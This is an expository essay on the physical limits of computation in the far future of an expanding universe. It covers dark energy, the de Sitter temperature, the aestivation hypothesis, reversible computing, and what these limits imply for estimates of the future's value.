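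Weakening dark energy would remove the temperature floor only if its density kept falling towards zero. The de Sitter temperature is proportional to the square root of that density, so if the density levelled off at a hundredth of its present value, the floor would be ten times lower. In a model close to DESI's best fit, Lahav and Shah find that matter comes to dominate again in about six billion years and that the expansion continues forever but keeps slowing. The universe would then cool quickly enough for Dyson's scheme, although Krauss and Starkman's other objections would remain. The model relies on a formula fitted to past observations, and that formula makes w rise without limit in the far future, so the model shows only what could happen.

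Weakening dark energy could also be fatal to life. If it became too weak to counteract gravity, the expansion might stop and reverse, and the universe would end in a Big Crunch. Lahav and Shah say this would take either a negative cosmological constant or decaying dark energy in a universe with enough matter to curve space closed. Current data favour neither.

### Baby universes and the Big Crunch

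The extropians had been discussing escape routes since the preprint came out. Their transhumanist movement began in California in the late 1980s and hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Many of them expected to live for a very long time, so the end of the universe concerned them personally. On 25 October 1999 Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the backup calculation, told their mailing list in *Cold and Dark?* that Krauss and Starkman's paper was "really bad news". He thought that Dyson's hope was gone and that the best remaining hope was to escape into another universe.

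He took the idea from Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*. They accept that no civilisation can last forever and ask whether one could send its knowledge, or a device that would rebuild it, into a new universe. According to the theory of inflation, our universe began with a burst of extremely rapid expansion. The positive cosmological constant that dooms each civilisation should also cause small regions of empty space to occasionally start inflating again and produce new galaxies, where new civilisations could live.

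The simplest plan is to put a message in a durable container and wait for a new region to swallow it. But black holes also appear at random in empty space, and they are about e^(10^122) times more common than new regions, so a civilisation would have to send more than that many containers to expect one to get through.

A civilization could instead try to start a new region by crushing matter into a black hole around the message container. The chance of success is higher if the new region inflates faster, but faster inflation tears apart all but the smallest containers. Garriga and colleagues put the maximum message at between 10^13 and 10^68 bits for typical theories of inflation, compared with about 10^15 for all the books in the Library of Congress. With the fastest inflation in that range, each attempt has roughly an e^(-10^14) chance of success. Even for a message as short as one book,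 the chance is at most about e^(-10^8). Creating a region without relying on chance would take large amounts of negative energy, which known physics appears to forbid. Garriga and colleagues suggest, half-jokingly, that this is a good reason to fund research on negative energy.

Fabulich (1999) objected on the mailing list that this would not be endless life. A container of limited size can carry only a limited number of different messages, so a civilisation that kept escaping would eventually live the same life again. Garriga and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that the accumulation of knowledge must eventually stop. Their scheme does not refute the narrow or the general claim for any single civilisation, but explores a possibility that Krauss and Starkman had left open.

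Finney (1999) replied to Sandberg that the physicist Frank Tipler had made the argument first. He quoted Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality*, where Tipler argues that the expansion of a flat universe stretches signals so much that sending one across an inhabited region would eventually take unlimited energy. In an open universe, Tipler argues, matter spreads out too quickly to form the ever larger structures that an unlimited memory would need. This passage anticipates the general claim more than the narrow one, but Freese and Kinney credit the narrow claim to a 1986 book by Tipler and Barrow.

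Tipler himself hoped for a Big Crunch, in which he thought an infinite amount of computation could take place in the finite time before the end. In an email exchange reported in a post of 19 October 1999, apparently also by Finney, Krauss said that he doubted this, and that he and Starkman were talking only about universes that expand forever. Tipler's proposal therefore contradicts neither of their claims. Fabulich hoped that people would find a way to cause a Big Crunch if one wasn't going to happen anyway.

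Finney also expected cosmologists to revise their picture of the universe a couple of times within twenty years. They had not done so by 2019, when the standard theory still included a cosmological constant. The first serious hints against the constant came in 2024.

### Bringing galaxies home

Bradbury (1999), in *Humpty Dumpty Sat on a Wall*, doubted that there was a cosmological constant, because old and recent supernovae might differ in composition and therefore in brightness. In case there was one, he proposed sending out 200 billion small AI-controlled ships within fifty years, at 99% of the speed of light. At each galaxy, the ships would spend a billion years turning it into a spacecraft, and then fly it home before the expansion carried it out of reach. Sandberg replied that this sounded reasonable, though he worried that the collected matter might collapse and that a single enormous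 computer would have trouble getting rid of its heat.

He later helped to work out how much matter such a plan could recover, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2016), a paper on why we see no alien civilisations. The calculation assumes that each galaxy turns part of its own mass into energy to push the rest back. More distant galaxies recede faster, so they have to convert more of their mass. A galaxy receding at half the speed of light would arrive with about 58% of its mass, and one receding at 90% of the speed of light with about 23%. Galaxies also keep receding while the colonists travel to them, which makes the return harder.

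Allowing for this, and assuming that the colonists travel at almost the speed of light, they estimate that a civilisation could bring back 7.7% of the mass it can reach. This is 2,705 times as much as a typical supercluster contains. If gas and dark matter can't power the journey, the yield is about a hundred times smaller, and pulling matter out of galaxy clusters also uses up some energy. In 2018 the physicist Dan Hooper proposed moving individual stars instead, by surrounding them with energy collectors and using their own light to propel them. He estimated that this could increase a civilisation's energy supply several thousand times.

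Neither version overcomes the limit set by the minimum temperature. If every thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, then 2,705 times as much matter allows at most 2,705 times as many thoughts.

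## How much computation remains, and what that means for the value of the future

If empty space never gets colder than the de Sitter temperature, erasing a bit always takes at least a certain amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can erase only a finite number of bits. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, had already argued that thermodynamics allows a numerical estimate of the most information any device could process. In their 2004 paper *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated that a civilisation in an accelerating universe could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits at its home base over its entire future.

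### The 2004 limit

The calculation begins with a shell of self-replicating machines that leaves home at almost the speed of light. Wherever the machines find matter, they turn it into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the radiation back. Suppose some matter now lies at a fraction x of the distance to the horizon. The share of its energy that reaches home is

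(1 − 2x) / (1 − x)

Two thirds of the energy from matter a quarter of the way to the horizon can reach home. None can reach home from halfway or beyond, because by the time the machines arrive there, light can no longer make the return trip. Only matter in the inner eighth of the volume inside the horizon is therefore useful.

Krauss and Starkman estimate that life could collect at most 1/64 of the energy of all the matter now inside the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules. That share looks too low, because their integral reduces the density of matter as space expands, even though each shell of matter keeps the same mass. Without this extra reduction, the share is about 1/22, which would raise the limit roughly threefold.

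Dividing 3.5 × 10^67 joules by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at the de Sitter temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If a human mind needs 10^23 bits per moment, as Dyson estimated, this is enough for about 10^97 moments, or more than 10^87 lives of a hundred years each. Krauss and Starkman also point out that, since 10^120 is about 2^400, computing power that doubled every 18 months would reach the limit within 600 years.

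The machines could instead compute where they are and send home only the results. This avoids losing energy on the way, but each machine has limited time before it loses contact, and Krauss and Starkman estimate that the total would be about a sixth as large.

Krauss and Starkman note that their limit is close to the one Lloyd (2002) calculated for the past in *Computational capacity of the universe*, which is that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began. Lloyd, however, counted elementary steps of any kind, while Krauss and Starkman counted steps that release heat. They also derive the same number from the largest entropy that the collected energy could have at the de Sitter temperature, which limits how much a computer can store. For a reversible computer, which avoids the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, 10^120 therefore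 limits memory but not the number of steps.

### Waiting for the cold

The price of an erasure falls with temperature, so a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible seems to have a reason to postpone its computing. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the biologists' word for sleeping through a hot summer. For a single joule the arithmetic looks like this:

| When the joule is spent | Background temperature | Least energy per erasure | Erasures |
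|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| In about 270 billion years | 10^-8 K | 9.6 × 10^-32 J | 1.0 × 10^31 |
| In a little over a trillion years | 2.67 × 10^-30 K | 2.6 × 10^-53 J | 3.9 × 10^52 |

Waiting until the end multiplies the number of possible erasures by 10^30. Using the Earth's mass then would allow about a hundred times as many erasures as using the whole observable universe now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate the final temperature from today's expansion rate. The long-run rate is slightly lower and gives about 2.2 × 10^-30 K, which would raise the last figure in the table by roughly a fifth.

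But a working civilisation heats itself, which takes away much of the gain. One that filled a supercluster 160 million light years in radius and used a single watt would have a temperature of 2.8 × 10^-11 K, about ten billion billion times the temperature floor. With a fixed store of energy, the total number of bit erasures is proportional to the inverse fourth root of the power, so a civilisation has to use energy 10,000 times more slowly to get ten times as much done.

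Sandberg and colleagues give three totals, all for a civilisation that consumes the ordinary matter of one supercluster:

| Total erasures | Working temperature | Power | Duration | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^80 (should be about 10^90) | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | The work must finish before protons decay |
| 10^93 | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 5.7 × 10^44 years | Matter lasts, but further cooling no longer reduces errors |
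| 10^115 | Near 10^-30 K | About 10^-75 W | Over 10^125 years | Matter lasts, and each erasure costs a pause of 10^17 years |

The figure of 10^80 looks like a mistake, because the power, duration and temperature given for this case imply about 10^90. If protons decay after 10^33 years, this case is also the only one of the three that a civilisation could reach. The figure of 10^115 fits well with Krauss and Starkman's limit, since they assume their civilisation can gather about 200,000 times as much energy.

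Sandberg and colleagues accept that the de Sitter temperature makes the total amount of computation finite, but they also use it to explain when a civilisation would start computing. If the universe cooled forever, a civilisation could always compute more by waiting a little longer, and one that reasoned this way would never compute anything. Because there is a lowest temperature, waiting eventually stops helping, and the civilisation has a reason to begin.

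They add that the horizon's radiation restores the thermal contact that Krauss and Starkman thought a society would lose, because it never thins out as the microwave background does. This is right in principle, but the pause of 10^17 years comes from a formula for an ideal opaque radiator, which must be much larger than the wavelengths it emits. At the de Sitter temperature, a typical wavelength is over 100 billion light years, hundreds of times the width of the supercluster, so the real pauses would probably be much longer.

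Sandberg and colleagues suggested that aliens may be aestivating, or sleeping, as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large, old universe. A sleeping civilisation should still stop matter from escaping beyond its reach, so astronomers could look for places where unusually little matter escapes.

### Negentropy

The case for sleeping depends on computation using up energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasing bits uses up negentropy instead, which is how far a system is from maximum disorder. Erasing one bit takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

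The temperature in Landauer's formula is that of the surroundings that absorb the heat, but a civilisation need not send its disorder there. It can swap a random bit for a zero in a blank memory, or it can run an ideal engine between a hot body and a cold one and let the cold one take up the disorder. The engine works until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased by then is

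N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max their entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky doesn't come into it. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, and a civilisation can spend that negentropy whenever it likes.

Waiting does pay once everything within reach has settled to a single temperature T_R and only the contrast with the background is left. For a body with constant heat capacity C and a background at temperature T, the number of erasures is

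N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If the body is twice as hot as the background, the bracket equals 0.31. If its owners wait until the body is a hundred times hotter than the background, the bracket equals 94, so waiting yields about 300 times as much computation. Using up each small temperature difference as the background cools yields almost nothing, because the gain from each step is proportional to the square of the drop in temperature.

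Even then, instead of waiting, the civilisation could build an insulated box, trap some of today's background radiation in it, and use the contents as another heat reservoir for an engine. It could keep doing this as long as it had matter for boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only for a civilisation that already controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to one temperature.

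Bennett and colleagues' argument removes the reason for aliens to sit idle now, but it has much less effect on the total amount of computation possible. A civilisation that spends its present negentropy reversibly still has its energy, and their formula gives a late yield proportional to 1/T, where T is temperature. Sandberg and colleagues' figures therefore still hold as ideal upper limits, provided the early waste heat stays contained for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues set aside the limits of insulation. They also acknowledge that a finite supply of background photons might invalidate both their argument and the one they criticise.

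They advise starting early and running slowly. Real reversible computers have something like friction, and the negentropy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. In a blog post about the paper, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that a civilisation would need to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attackers.

Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, but neither he nor his co-authors seem to have published a reply. Hanson had already made this objection on the extropians' mailing list in *the ultimate refrigerator* (1997), and he and Sandberg argued about it there again before the aestivation paper came out. In *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg (2014) agreed that a blank memory could absorb a random bit, but asked how anyone could put a bit into the background radiation reversibly. He also suspected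 that preparing ordered material for later error correction would take less energy in the cold. Hanson (2014) answered under the same title that the background is in effect one more memory to swap bits with. He thought the real constraint was the long time needed to build and exploit black holes, which hold by far the largest potential for entropy.

A simpler reason black holes weaken the case for waiting is that a civilisation near one already has a very cold place to send its heat, although the heat flows in slowly. A black hole with a billion times the mass of the sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 K, far below that of today's cosmic background. Sandberg and colleagues calculate in a footnote that the background will not become colder than such a hole for another 520 billion years.

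### From physical limits to stakes

These totals matter to ethics because they measure how much a civilisation could gain or lose. In *Forecast for the Next Eon* (2002), Ćirković argued that cosmology becomes a practical concern long before the universe runs down, at least for a community that wants to maximise its creative potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He cites Ćirković's estimate that every century of delay in settling our supercluster loses about 10^46 potential lives, but warns that no known technology could use all the entropy the estimate assumes. Bostrom's own estimate is 10^38 lives per century, assuming starlight powered computers running human minds.

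Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay of millions of years would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Aestivation strengthens this conclusion. A star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation able to convert mass into energy loses little by letting the stars burn. Its main loss from delay is the galaxies that move out of reach. The possible future is also much larger, which Sandberg and colleagues say makes it more important to reduce risks early.

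In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value, unless present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits economic growth. The physics of information and the limited ability of physical beings to place value on outcomes set a far higher limit on value in a much broader sense. This finiteness helps anyone who compares futures by adding up their value, because a one per cent chance of losing a finite future is a hundredth as bad as losing it for certain, whereas both losses would be infinite if the future's value were infinite.

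### Erasures, distinct thoughts or running time

The totals above count erasures, which may not determine how much value the future can hold. In a 2011 post called *Negentropy Overrated?*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that if moral value comes from computation, negentropy will not be a very important resource in the distant future. A reversible computer can do what an ordinary one does with modest extra time and memory. It calculates an intermediate result, copies what it needs into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear away the scratch work. Applying a function 128 times this way takes about 2,100 runs of the function and 11 times the memory, but produces no waste heat. A civilisation could compute for an immense time and use up negentropy only for the records it kept.

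Suppose value grows with the number of bits erased, as it would if every experience had to create some disorder. Value is then limited to what around 10^120 erasures can support, and how cold the universe is matters a great deal.

If the value of the future grows with the number of different computations, memory limits it far more than energy does. The ceiling is the number of states that a reversible machine's memory can take. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster's matter could store about 10^69 bits, which allows 2^(10^69) states. That number has about 3 × 10^68 digits, whereas Krauss and Starkman's limit has 121.

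If a repeated life is worth as much as a new one, even the number of states doesn't limit the total value, which grows for as long as the machine runs. A utilitarian who cares about how experiences feel may see no reason to stop counting them when they begin to repeat.

Errors narrow the gap between these answers. A reversible machine still makes mistakes, and correcting them means erasing information. If a machine erred once in 10^20 steps, and each correction required one erasure, 10^93 erasures would allow 10^113 steps. Reaching 2^(10^69) steps would require an error rate far lower than any physical component seems likely to achieve. In the 2014 discussion, Sandberg cited a proof that reversible circuits exposed to noise must grow exponentially with the number of successive steps, so wiping the memory eventually becomes the better option. Hanson doubted that the proof modelled the interesting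 case. He expected cosmic rays to be the main problem, and a civilisation could deal with those by running the same calculation in several distant places and using the majority result.

Christiano's argument therefore raises the limit on computation by a factor that depends on how reliable machines can become. With a cosmological constant, the number of steps stays finite unless errors keep getting rarer forever. Sandberg and colleagues raise a different doubt about their own estimate. If there were a way to turn energy into value without computing, temperature would not matter.

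### A small chance that the physics is wrong

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, one commenter puts the chance that present physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities at more than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of infinity is still infinite, the expected value of the future would be infinite too. The commenter accepts that one might ignore extremely small probabilities but does not think 0.1% is small enough to ignore.

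The objection is good, and the recent evidence that dark energy is changing strengthens it. It would now be hard to argue that the temperature floor has less than a one in a thousand chance of disappearing. Krauss and Starkman's other objections lower the probability of endless thought, but not to zero.

So anyone who maximises expected value without an upper bound must still account for infinite value. But this gives them very little guidance, because every action that leaves some chance of an infinite future has the same infinite expected value. If there is also some chance of infinite suffering, the sum is undefined. They could rank actions by how likely they make an infinitely good outcome, but then the 10^97 moments that known physics seems to allow would only break ties. People would be risking a vast future they have good reason to believe in for an infinite one they have almost no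 reason to expect.

Even if the value of the future is certain to be finite, its average across the possibilities can be infinite, a problem the same discussion credits to Michael Dickens. If the future had a one in two chance of being worth 2 units, a one in four chance of being worth 4, and so on without end, each possibility would add one unit to the average, making it infinite. Someone who is certain that value has a limit, but unsure where that limit lies, could face this problem.

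Space may also contain infinitely many galaxies beyond the horizon, in which case the universe could hold infinite value whatever we do. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that this need not stop us from deciding what to do. On many ways of extending addition to infinite worlds, people who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. With a cosmological constant, the horizon guarantees that the part we can affect is finite. If dark energy fades and the expansion keeps slowing, that part may have no limit. The argument would then need Tarsney and Wilkinson's other condition, that we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe.
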